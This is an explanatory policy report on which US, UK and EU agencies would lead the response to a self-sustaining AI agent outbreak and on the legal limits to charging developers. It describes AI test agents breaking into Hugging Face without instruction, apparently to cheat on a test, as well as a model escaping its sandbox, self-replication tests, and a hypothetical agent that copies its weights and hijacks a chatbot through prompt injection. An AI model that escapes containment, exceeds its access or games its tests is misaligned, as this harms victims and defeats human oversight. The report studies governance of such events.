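# Which Government Agency Would Take Charge of an AI Agent Outbreak

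## What an AI agent outbreak is, and the agencies that might handle it

An AI agent outbreak is a population of AI agents that keeps running, copying itself or attacking systems without authorization from its developer or any owner. No single agency in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union is in charge of handling one. Police forces, cyber defence agencies, intelligence services and AI regulators could each claim responsibility for part of the response. Which agency acts first depends largely on whether officials see the event as a botnet, a cyberattack or an AI failure.

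### Basic terms

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task on its own. The model receives a goal and chooses a step, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the step, and the model reads the result and chooses the next step. One model can run as thousands of separate agents at once.

Developers often test agents in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can run and how it can affect the outside world. For some tasks, the developer also switches off internet access. But a sandbox is also software, and an agent that is good at finding software flaws may find one in it.

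An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without its developer's involvement. The download contains the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model can cut off access to it, but once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can shut off every copy.

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an operator, usually a criminal group or a state, controls remotely. The operator sends orders through a command channel and uses the machines to flood websites with traffic, send spam or hide the origin of other attacks. An AI agent outbreak might also run on hijacked computers, but the agents can pick their own targets and change their methods without an operator.

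### What counts as an outbreak

Most attacks that involve AI agents are not outbreaks, because a person directs them. On 30 November 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits that let attackers hand much of a break-in to agents. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), CISA found that these tools let attackers use the same techniques against the same weaknesses, but faster and at larger scale.

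An attack can be very highly automated without being an outbreak. In a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that became public in November 2025, the AI model Claude carried out most of the operations by itself. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that people still directed and oversaw it. Such a campaign would become an outbreak only if the agents kept operating after the people behind them could no longer direct or stop them, for example after an arrest.

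Agents also do damage while carrying out assigned tasks. An agent with permission to tidy a database may accidentally delete the wrong records, but its owner can stop it and has to answer for the loss. Under joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and its partners in allied countries, organisations that use agents are responsible for anticipating what could go wrong and monitoring the agents.

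Leaving a sandbox is also not enough to count as an outbreak. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview once broke out of its sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not go on to hack anyone outside.

The nearest real case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company without instructions from any person. METR, an outside evaluation group, puts their number at about 700 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The break-in falls short of a self-sustaining outbreak because the agents existed only as OpenAI's test runs. Their activity dropped after many of the runs ended on 12 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI then shut down the family of models that had driven the attack, finishing on 29 July.

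A self-sustaining population of agents would need somewhere to run that no single company could switch off. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, splits the ability to do this into parts that testers can measure separately. An agent has to obtain resources, such as a cloud computing account, obtain a set of model weights, get copies running on other machines, and stay on those machines. The replication test also checks whether a copy can make further copies, since a population that cannot do this dies out as defenders find its machines.

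An outbreak is one form of loss of control, a broader term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system acting on its own. Lawmakers have found the broader term hard to define. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means using adversarial methods to look for a system's flaws.) The wording leaves it unclear whether the definition would cover OpenAI's agents, which began inside a structured test and ended up on another company's servers.

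### Three names and what each presumes

Officials will have to call the event something before they know what it is.

If agencies call the outbreak a botnet, they presume it has a criminal operator, and their job is to trace the command channel back to a person, seize servers and make arrests. The technical traces may fit the name very well. According to OpenAI, during the July break-in a script on hijacked Hugging Face servers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public file, much as the machines in a botnet do, but agents had written those commands.

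Calling an incident a "cyberattack" implies an adversary, often a foreign state seeking secrets or disruption. The central task becomes attribution, which means establishing who or what carried out the attack and on whose behalf. Investigators compare the tools and targets with those of known groups, and governments consider sanctions or retaliation. Hugging Face alerted the FBI to an intruder that, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), turned out to be neither a human hacker nor a foreign adversary. In a more serious case, a government looking for a sponsor that didn't exist might blame an innocent state.

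Calling an outbreak an "AI failure" assumes that the system has a defect. Investigators ask how the developer trained the model, what the test rewarded and why the safeguards did not hold, and the remedies fall on the developer. This approach works best when a developer still controls the model, and it leaves much of the response undecided. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental loss of control, for instance when many systems interact too fast for people to step in, from adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced system intentionally works to undermine human control. It recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidents and escalating measures against an adversarial system. An AI regulator could therefore start by investigating a product defect and find that it needs a defence agency's methods.

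More than one name could fit the same outbreak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, raises the possibility that a government could lose control of its own cyber agents, and warns about escalation. The government that launched the agents would see an AI failure, while the country they hit would see a cyberattack.

The Morris worm, an older case, shows how the categories overlap. In November 1988 this program, which copied itself from one computer to the next, infected thousands of machines within a day. Its author, a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, had misjudged how fast it would spread, so the scale of the damage was partly due to a design error. Prosecutors still convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US criminal law against hacking. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response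 to future incidents. The criminal case and the defensive work proceeded at the same time, but the police had a human author to find, which may not be true in an AI agent outbreak.

### Four jobs

An agency can "own" an event in several senses. A lead agency has the formal duty to direct one part of the response and may have no authority over the rest. Four jobs matter most in an AI agent outbreak.

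The agency that receives the first report decides who else should know. A company under attack may call the police, while a developer whose model misbehaves may have to tell a regulator. Covino and colleagues note that no US federal rule requires developers to report incidents with models they use only internally, so the victim's report may be the only one the federal government gets.

The lead investigator chooses which evidence to collect. In an outbreak, the victims' computers hold traces of what the agents did, and the developer may hold records of the agents' reasoning. METR could study about 1,300 transcripts in its inquiry into the July break-in because OpenAI agreed to share them.

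**Ordering emergency measures.** Somebody may have to make a company cut a network connection or stop running a model within hours. The US government has already stretched an existing power to do something similar. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Lieu's bill would explicitly authorize the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to order a shutdown. Deciding when to use such a power is a separate problem. A July 2025 study for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

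**Lasting remedies** include prison sentences, fines, compensation and new rules on how developers test their models. Courts, regulators and legislatures all help impose them. US law offers no obvious way to do so for hacks by AI agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers or a new statute.

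In a single American outbreak, different agencies could easily handle these four tasks. For example, the victim might report to the FBI, which would open a criminal case, while the Commerce Department might restrict the model and a state attorney general might sue the developer a few months later.

### The agencies

The table lists the main bodies as of December 2026. Here, "compel" means to make a person or organisation hand over evidence or take some action.

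| If officials call it | Place | Body | Basic power | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | US | FBI and Department of Justice | Investigate and prosecute federal computer crimes | Yes, through warrants, subpoenas and court orders |
| Botnet | UK | National Crime Agency | Investigates serious and organised crime, including hacking | Yes, through warrants and court orders |
| Botnet | EU | National police and prosecutors | Investigate and prosecute under national law | Yes, under national law |
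| Botnet | EU | Europol | Pools intelligence and supports national police | No |
| Cyberattack | US | CISA | Helps victims protect and restore their systems | Mainly federal civilian agencies; it cannot order a company to shut down a model |
| Cyberattack | US | National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security systems | Private companies only under surveillance law |
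| Cyberattack | US | Cyber Command | Runs military operations in cyberspace | No; it acts on networks directly |
| Cyberattack | UK | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ | Advises organisations and helps victims | No |
| Cyberattack | UK | GCHQ | Gathers signals intelligence and takes part in offensive cyber operations | Communications companies, under warrant |
| Cyberattack | EU | National cybersecurity authorities | Supervise the security of essential services and other important organisations | Yes, the organisations they supervise |
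| Cyberattack | EU | ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Advises and supports member states | No |
| AI failure | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with developers | No |
| AI failure | US | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Controls exports of sensitive technology | Yes, within export law |
| AI failure | US | California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents | No; the state's attorney general can sue for penalties |
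| AI failure | UK | UK AISI | Tests models and does research | No |
| AI failure | EU | AI Office, in the European Commission | Enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Yes, the companies that provide the models |

Criminal investigators have the widest reach, because a warrant can bind anyone who holds evidence, whether or not they built the model. The AI bodies differ more in their powers. CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers' cooperation, while the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine providers that don't comply. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, but they would do little about copies running on other people's machines. The EU is weaker than the US and UK on national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state, so if an outbreak looked like a foreign attack,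 much of the response would move from Brussels to the national capitals.

An agency listed in the table may not take part in the response. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described CISA as having shrinking resources and a diminished role. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that by November, public discussion of the White House's new AI task force left out CISA, and that experts thought the group might struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

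CISA still writes guidance with other agencies. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October it joined the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, in setting out ten voluntary practices for handling rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting. The same month, CISA and the NSA led the release of voluntary guidance on stronger sandboxes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

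## How the first report decides where an event goes

An AI agent outbreak would probably reach the US government as a report of a break-in. The company reporting it would know roughly what had happened to its computers, but perhaps not who or what had done it. Officials would then pass the report along under rules that date from 2016, when officials could assume a person was behind any break-in.

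### From the break-in to the first report

Suppose an accounting firm discovers that an intruder logged in to its network overnight with an employee's stolen password, created new accounts and ran thousands of commands from a rented cloud server. The intruder could be a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent that nobody is directing. The speed suggests automation, but human attackers now use agents too. Even Hugging Face, which works with AI models every day, spent five days in July 2026 not knowing what had attacked it.

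The firm first has to decide whether to tell the government. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, says that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, and that reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

A mandatory reporting rule for critical infrastructure is overdue. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Once CISA's rule under the act takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. By July 2026 it expected to finish in September, after a lapse in its parent department's funding had delayed meetings with industry, according to Nextgov/FCW's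 *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending as of 10 November.

The final text of CISA's incident reporting rule is not public. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope than the one proposed, and the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that it is unclear how much CISA has changed. An accounting firm could easily fall outside the rule. State and EU laws, each with its own threshold, separately require AI developers to report incidents, but a developer may not know that the agents in the firm's network are its own.

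If the firm does report to CISA, it fills in a form. According to Mascellino, the version CISA released on 9 November 2026 asks whether the incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider threat. Other questions use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for describing how adversaries behave. The firm would presumably choose "hacking techniques", which would be correct whether the intruder was a human or an AI agent. The report would then enter the system as a cyberattack without anyone having considered the alternatives.

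The form could still help reveal an outbreak. CISA wants the more detailed answers so it can connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. If forty companies described the same unusual sequence of steps on the same night, an analyst might well suspect a common cause.

### Presidential Policy Directive 41

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016 to settle which agencies do what after a cyber incident. His homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help companies and citizens know whom to call, according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*.

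The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers or the information on them. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so the break-in at the accounting firm counts whatever caused it. The first agency to hear of an incident must quickly notify the other relevant agencies, so in principle it should make little difference whether the firm calls the FBI or CISA.

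Agencies work on three things at once, and in a significant incident each has a lead agency:

- **Threat response** goes to the Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint task force of investigators. They collect evidence at the victim's site, attribute the attack, link it to other incidents and look for ways to disrupt whoever is responsible.
- **Asset response** goes to the Department of Homeland Security, through a cyber centre that is now part of CISA. It helps victims to protect and repair their systems, and identifies other organisations with the same weakness.
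- **Intelligence support** goes to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It pulls together what the agencies know, identifies gaps and supports efforts to weaken an adversary.

A significant incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. One break-in at an accounting firm would not qualify. Related incidents can qualify together, but somebody has to notice that they are related. An outbreak that did a little damage in each of several hundred places might therefore not be treated as significant for some time.

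The government can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident. It does so when senior White House committees order one, or when any two of the agencies that normally take part in cyber policy meetings request one. It must also form one if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The group normally includes the three lead agencies and the department responsible for each affected sector, such as the Treasury for banks. It can also bring in other agencies and private companies.

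CAISI, the government's AI testing body, has no automatic role in the response to a cyber incident. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) assigns departments to each sector of critical infrastructure, but it assigns no sector to the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Commerce normally sends a senior official to the Cyber Response Group, the White House body that sets policy during such incidents. CAISI's experts could join the response that way, but probably only after someone had decided that the event was partly an AI problem.

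The directive also leaves a gap in the review that follows an event. When a coordination group dissolves, the White House official who chairs the Cyber Response Group must order a review of how the government responded, with a report due within 30 days. The review does not have to explain how a developer trained the agents or why a test failed to contain them.

PPD-41 still appears to be in force, and its three-way division stands until the president replaces the directive. A 2025 executive order on infrastructure resilience put several response policies under review, but not PPD-41, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. A draft update of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), which explains how government and industry would carry out the directive, keeps it as the basis. But DiMolfetta's *Trump admin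 to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, citing four people familiar with the plans, reported that officials intended to re-examine PPD-41, including its lead agencies.

### Two boxes for AI incidents

PPD-41 has no separate track for incidents caused by AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to add AI to the government's incident response practices. Raunak, of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Cihon, of CAISI, presented a first sketch, *AI Incident Management* (2026), at a NIST workshop on 14 May. The paper proposes sorting incidents into two categories.

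In the first, "AI under attack", someone compromises the security of an AI system. Raunak and Cihon call this "AI as the object". Their examples include stealing a model, tampering with its training data, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads).

The second category, "misuse or malfunction", also described as "AI as the subject", covers harm from using an AI system or from its failure. Misuse includes criminals using a model to help make a bioweapon, and a state using accounts with an AI company to run cyber operations. Malfunctions include false answers and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

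NIST and CAISI planned a workstream for each category, one to update existing cybersecurity practices to deal with attacks on AI and the other to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, concentrating on harm to national security and public safety. The scheme was provisional. Raunak and Cihon called the definitions "working" ones and asked the audience whether existing guidance was already good enough.

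The definition for the first category comes from the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025 by CISA. (The JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry.) The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as one that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or created, or of information stored on any of these. This is much narrower than PPD-41, which covers computers in general. The accounting firm has had a cyber incident under PPD-41 even if it owns no AI, but it needs an affected AI system before it has an AI incident under the playbook.

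The way CISA prepared the playbook helps explain its emphasis. The agency held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 AI experts from government and industry practised responding to a security incident involving an AI-enabled system. The list of participants includes OpenAI, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department, but no government body that tests AI models. Several participating companies described the exercise as practice for attacks on AI systems. That was a reasonable priority when few models could have broken into anything by themselves.

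The May 2026 workshop followed the same division. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* lists incident responders from the security company CrowdStrike and from Amazon's cloud business in the session on attacks. The speakers on misuse and malfunction included the heads of the AI Incident Database, which catalogues failures, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The two sessions drew on different expertise, and responding to a break-in by an AI agent would require both kinds. A later panel did discuss who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved. One panellist worked on public policy at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked two months later.

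### Sorting one break-in

Suppose the accounting firm's intruder was an agent that had escaped from a developer's test. No person told it to leave. It copied its model's weights to a rented server, broke into the firm, and took over the firm's customer service chatbot by planting instructions in a message. The table sorts each step by Raunak and Cihon's definitions and examples.

| What the agent did | AI under attack? | Misuse or malfunction? |
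|---|---|---|
| Broke out of the developer's sandbox | Perhaps, as a compromise of the infrastructure that an AI system runs on | Yes, as a malfunction, if it led to harm |
| Copied its weights to an outside server | Yes, as model theft, although the model was also the thief | Yes, as a malfunction, if it led to harm |
| Broke into the firm's accounts server | No, because the server ran no AI | Depends how one reads the definition |
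| Took over the firm's chatbot | Yes, as prompt injection | Depends how one reads the definition |

The problem in the last two rows arises because Raunak and Cihon limit the second category to harm "aside from compromise of security properties". A break-in compromises security, so on a broad reading of this exception, the attack on the accounts server belongs in neither category. But the exception probably refers only to the security of the AI system that caused the harm, since their examples of misuse include a state's cyber operations. On that reading, the attack on the server belongs under misuse or malfunction, and the attack on the chatbot belongs in both categories.

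Officials would still have to decide whether the event was misuse, meaning a person sent the agent, or a malfunction, meaning nobody did. The accounting firm cannot tell which, and may not even know that its intruder is an AI. The people sorting the report would need that answer to decide what kind of investigation to open, but finding it would itself take an investigation.

"Malfunction" is also an odd word for what happened. The agent may have broken in very competently, using skills its developer had deliberately trained, but the developer failed to control where it used them. An engineer looking for a fault in the model and a detective looking for an intruder could study the same logs and each miss what the other was looking for.

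NIST and CAISI could fix much of this by adding a third category for AI systems that attack other systems, or by letting an incident belong to both workstreams. October's joint practices for rogue AI agents suggest that the agencies can already work together on such cases, but the practices don't establish which agency would lead.

### Why the name might matter

Political scientists have argued for decades that the way people describe a problem affects who gets to deal with it.

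Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (1989) is the closest fit. Stone argues that people involved in politics compete to have their explanation of a problem accepted, because the explanation assigns blame and gives someone the authority to fix it. She sorts these explanations by two questions: whether somebody guided the action, and whether somebody intended the result. The answers give four types of cause, each of which could describe an outbreak:

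- **Intentional:** a person acted on purpose and wanted the result. Someone released the agents to do damage.
- **Inadvertent:** a person acted on purpose but did not want the result. A developer ran a risky test and failed to foresee the escape. Stone includes carelessness here.
- **Mechanical:** someone wanted the result, but the thing that brought it about had no will of its own. The agents keep working through a list of targets after police have arrested the person who wrote it.
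- **Accidental:** nobody guided the action or wanted the result. Stone's examples include earthquakes and machines that run amok.

An event described as intentional tends to go to the police or the military, and one described as inadvertent to regulators and civil courts. If everyone accepts that the outbreak was an accident, there is nobody to punish and the main task is repair. Developers therefore have a reason to call it an accident, while victims who want compensation have a reason to argue that someone was careless. Stone's scheme is harder to apply to AI agents because Stone had human purposes in mind. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so people could reasonably disagree about whether anything "guided" it.

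In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call the public understanding of an issue its policy image, and the institutions with authority over it its policy venues. In one of their main cases, nuclear power, Americans in the 1950s mostly saw the technology as a source of progress, and the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly committee in Congress controlled policy. As critics drew attention to its dangers, courts, other committees and state regulators became involved, and their scrutiny made the image worse still. Because image and venue can each change the other, finding that a name and an agency go together would not show which came first.

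"Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School" (2009), by Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, applies securitization theory to cyber security. The theory holds that when leaders successfully present something as a threat to survival, they can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that this is particularly easy in cyber security, because people can describe one failure as the start of a cascade across a whole society and must rely on technical experts whose judgements seem politically neutral.

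The main example is Estonia in 2007, when floods of traffic knocked government, bank and newspaper websites offline during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. Some officials and journalists called it a cyberwar, suspected Russia and looked to NATO for help. The only person convicted was an Estonian student, who was fined.

All three works mainly concern public arguments, and Baumgartner and Jones follow issues over decades. An official handling an outbreak might name it in an afternoon, with no public argument. The theories give good reasons to expect the name to have an effect, but little basis for estimating the size of that effect over days or weeks.

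### A prediction to test

The theories suggest two predictions about AI agent outbreaks. First, the name officials give an outbreak in the first few days will affect which agency leads. Second, the lead agency will affect which causes investigators examine and which remedies officials consider, even when outbreaks are technically similar.

Anyone with enough documents could check this prediction by recording the name given to the event in the first official statement, the lead agency two weeks later, the evidence that agency requested, the causes listed in its final account, and the remedies that followed. If the prediction is right, each agency would mostly ask its usual questions. A police-led inquiry would often not request the developer's training records even if it could get them, and an AI body might learn little about the victims' networks.

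A correlation between an event's first name and the agency chosen would not show that the name mattered. Officials may call an event a crime because it is a crime, in which case the facts explain both. The best evidence would come from a single event that two agencies investigated separately, or that officials renamed partway through. The first name would have mattered little if the two agencies found the same causes, or if the new name quickly brought in new investigators who started afresh.

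### Powers and budgets

The rival view is that agencies do what their legal powers, staff and habits allow, whatever anyone calls the event. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a well-known version of this argument, Graham Allison explained parts of the Cuban missile crisis by the standard routines of the organisations involved, which limited what leaders could order.

PPD-41 gives this view some support. The directive does not change any agency's legal authority, and agencies in a coordination group keep control of their own people and equipment. The three kinds of response also run at the same time, so calling the event an AI failure would not stop the FBI from seeking a warrant. It also would not give CAISI the power to make a developer hand over records.

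CISA's role in an outbreak also depends on its staffing. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (September 2026) described an agency about to rebuild its workforce while finishing the reporting rule and setting up a new structure for working with industry. While it is missing hundreds of important staff, CISA may struggle to lead asset response, however clearly the directive assigns it the job. If the new hires arrive, it could handle much more of an outbreak, even with no change in how officials classify the outbreak.

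Where an event goes also depends on who holds the top posts. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cyber policy, left in November 2026. Geller's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026) reports that he had lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security. Days later, the country's intelligence chief also became acting national cyber director, according to Geller's *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director* (2026). The White House wants the Senate to confirm Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent director. For now, the official responsible for intelligence support under PPD-41 also runs the White House's cyber office. That alone might lead intelligence agencies to pay more attention to an outbreak during this period.

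Both views can be partly right, since an agency may favour the name that fits its powers. But they lead to different predictions if officials first call an outbreak a cyberattack and later call it an AI failure, with no change in law or budgets. On the rival view, the FBI would continue much the same inquiry. If names matter, the FBI would start asking for the developer's training and test records, or another agency would take over and ask for them.

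## Cybercrime: the search for a culprit

When the FBI treats an outbreak as hacking, it looks for a person to charge. It also tries to disrupt the attack by taking over or cutting off the computers behind it, which can succeed without an arrest. In an AI agent outbreak, the FBI would rely largely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for both efforts. Congress wrote that law in the 1980s with human hackers in mind.

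### Following the trail

Suppose the accounting firm calls the FBI. Investigators copy the firm's logs and trace the intruder to a rented cloud server. The cloud company has records of who opened the account and how they paid. Prosecutors can force it to hand over those records with warrants, court orders and subpoenas under the Stored Communications Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains.

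In an ordinary case, payments and logins may lead to somebody who chose the target or hoped to profit. In an outbreak, the trail might end at an account that an agent opened for itself with a stolen card. It might also end at an AI developer, as it did after Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement. The developer would then be the obvious suspect, even if its staff had no more expected the attack than the victim had.

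*9-48.000*, the U.S. Department of Justice's policy on CFAA cases, requires local federal prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime section before bringing charges. If the case affects national security, they must also involve the National Security Division from the start of the investigation. Many outbreaks would probably involve both offices, at least until investigators had ruled out a foreign state.

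### What a hacking charge requires

The act is § 1030 of Title 18 (Crimes and Criminal Procedure) of the U.S. Code. Four of its offences are the most relevant to a break-in by AI agents.

| Offence | How the person got in | What followed | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | Obtained information | One year; five if, for example, the motive was profit or the information was worth over $5,000 |
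| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program, code or command | Intentionally caused damage | Ten years if the harm passed a threshold, such as $5,000 in losses; longer for serious injury or death |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | Recklessly caused damage | Five years if the harm passed the same threshold |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | Caused damage and loss, whatever the person intended | One year |

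The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost every computer on the internet. It defines "damage" as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The definition leaves out confidentiality, so an agent that copied files without changing anything has arguably caused no damage, though it has obtained information. The act also applies to companies, so prosecutors could charge a developer as well as its staff.

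The difficulty is the mental state that these offences require. Roughly, a person acts intentionally if they mean to do something, and knowingly if they are aware that they are doing it. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Three of the four offences require intentional access and the other requires intentional damage, so someone who carelessly let an agent escape has not committed any of them.

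Intent is often easy to show with a human hacker, because anyone who types in a stolen password knows the account belongs to someone else. In an outbreak, the agent types in the password, and the people responsible for the agent may know nothing about it. The agent's written reasoning might show that it recognised a real company's servers. But as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, what the agent understood does not by itself settle any legal question about intent.

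Prosecutors could try to treat the developer as an accomplice. Just Security distinguishes people who commit a crime from those who assist or encourage one, such as a person who helps plan a burglary. An accomplice normally has to want the crime to succeed, but a developer trying to keep its agents inside a sandbox wants the opposite. There would also be no criminal to assist, since the law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can commit a crime.

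Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider charging anyone over these hacks under the law's current wording. He also doubted that an amendment would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

The department's policy supports Bailey's view. It rules out a charge of access without authorization unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not identify its own models as the intruders until days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI's staff would have a good argument that they did not know those facts during the attack.

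A warning from the victim could change that, because under the policy a clear written demand to stop counts as evidence that a defendant knew they had no permission. If a victim identified the developer and sent such a demand, but the developer left the agents running, prosecutors would have a much better case for the period after the warning.

A month before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. The order mentions "employing AI agents" to take data, but its wording fits a criminal who sends agents out better than a developer who loses control of them. It also cannot change what prosecutors must prove.

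### Two arguments for charging a developer

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for criminal responsibility at a Senate hearing in September 2026. Johnson reports that Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any detailed account of the OpenAI incident. Ohm said the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's own confession.

A US federal court can generally convict a company for crimes its employees commit as part of their jobs, if they act at least partly for the company's benefit. If several hundred OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test result, prosecutors would easily find a defendant. It seems odd for a company to escape a charge because it gave the work to software.

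But an employee has intentions of their own, which the law attributes to the employer. To treat AI agents the same way, a court would have to find that agents can have intentions in the legal sense, or that developers are responsible for them as if they did. Benefit is also hard to show, because OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test, which made the test less useful to OpenAI. Ohm's argument is therefore better as a reason to change the law than as evidence that current law covers the case.

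Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents were capable of it. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju thinks another one is "at a minimum knowing".

There is evidence that OpenAI had some warning before July. California's lawsuit alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, in a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), cites a *Time* report that quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Neither source shows how many of the earlier incidents involved outside computers, which matters because an agent that breaks a rule inside a test gives less warning than one that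 hacks someone else's computer.

Kajunju's argument is stronger when a developer runs an agent many times. Suppose the developer knows that one test run in a thousand ends with the agent breaking into somebody else's computer. If it starts 5,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 per cent. The developer can be almost sure that a break-in will happen, even though it does not know which run will cause it or who the victim will be.

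Even so, criminal liability usually depends on what a defendant knew about a particular act. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but courts do not treat it as having knowingly killed them. More fundamentally, "knowing" may not be enough. In 1986, Congress changed the mental state for the offence of obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally", so that the law would not cover people who accessed someone else's files by accident.

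Repeated incidents would matter more in a civil suit for negligence, where a victim must show that the developer failed to prevent a foreseeable harm. Legal experts cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect this to be easier to argue if hacks by AI agents become more common.

### The Morris worm in court

The closest precedent is the prosecution of Robert Tappan Morris over his 1988 worm. According to the Second Circuit's decision on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm could enter a computer through a flaw in an email program or in a program for looking up users. It could also guess passwords, or exploit a feature that let users of one machine log in to another without a password.

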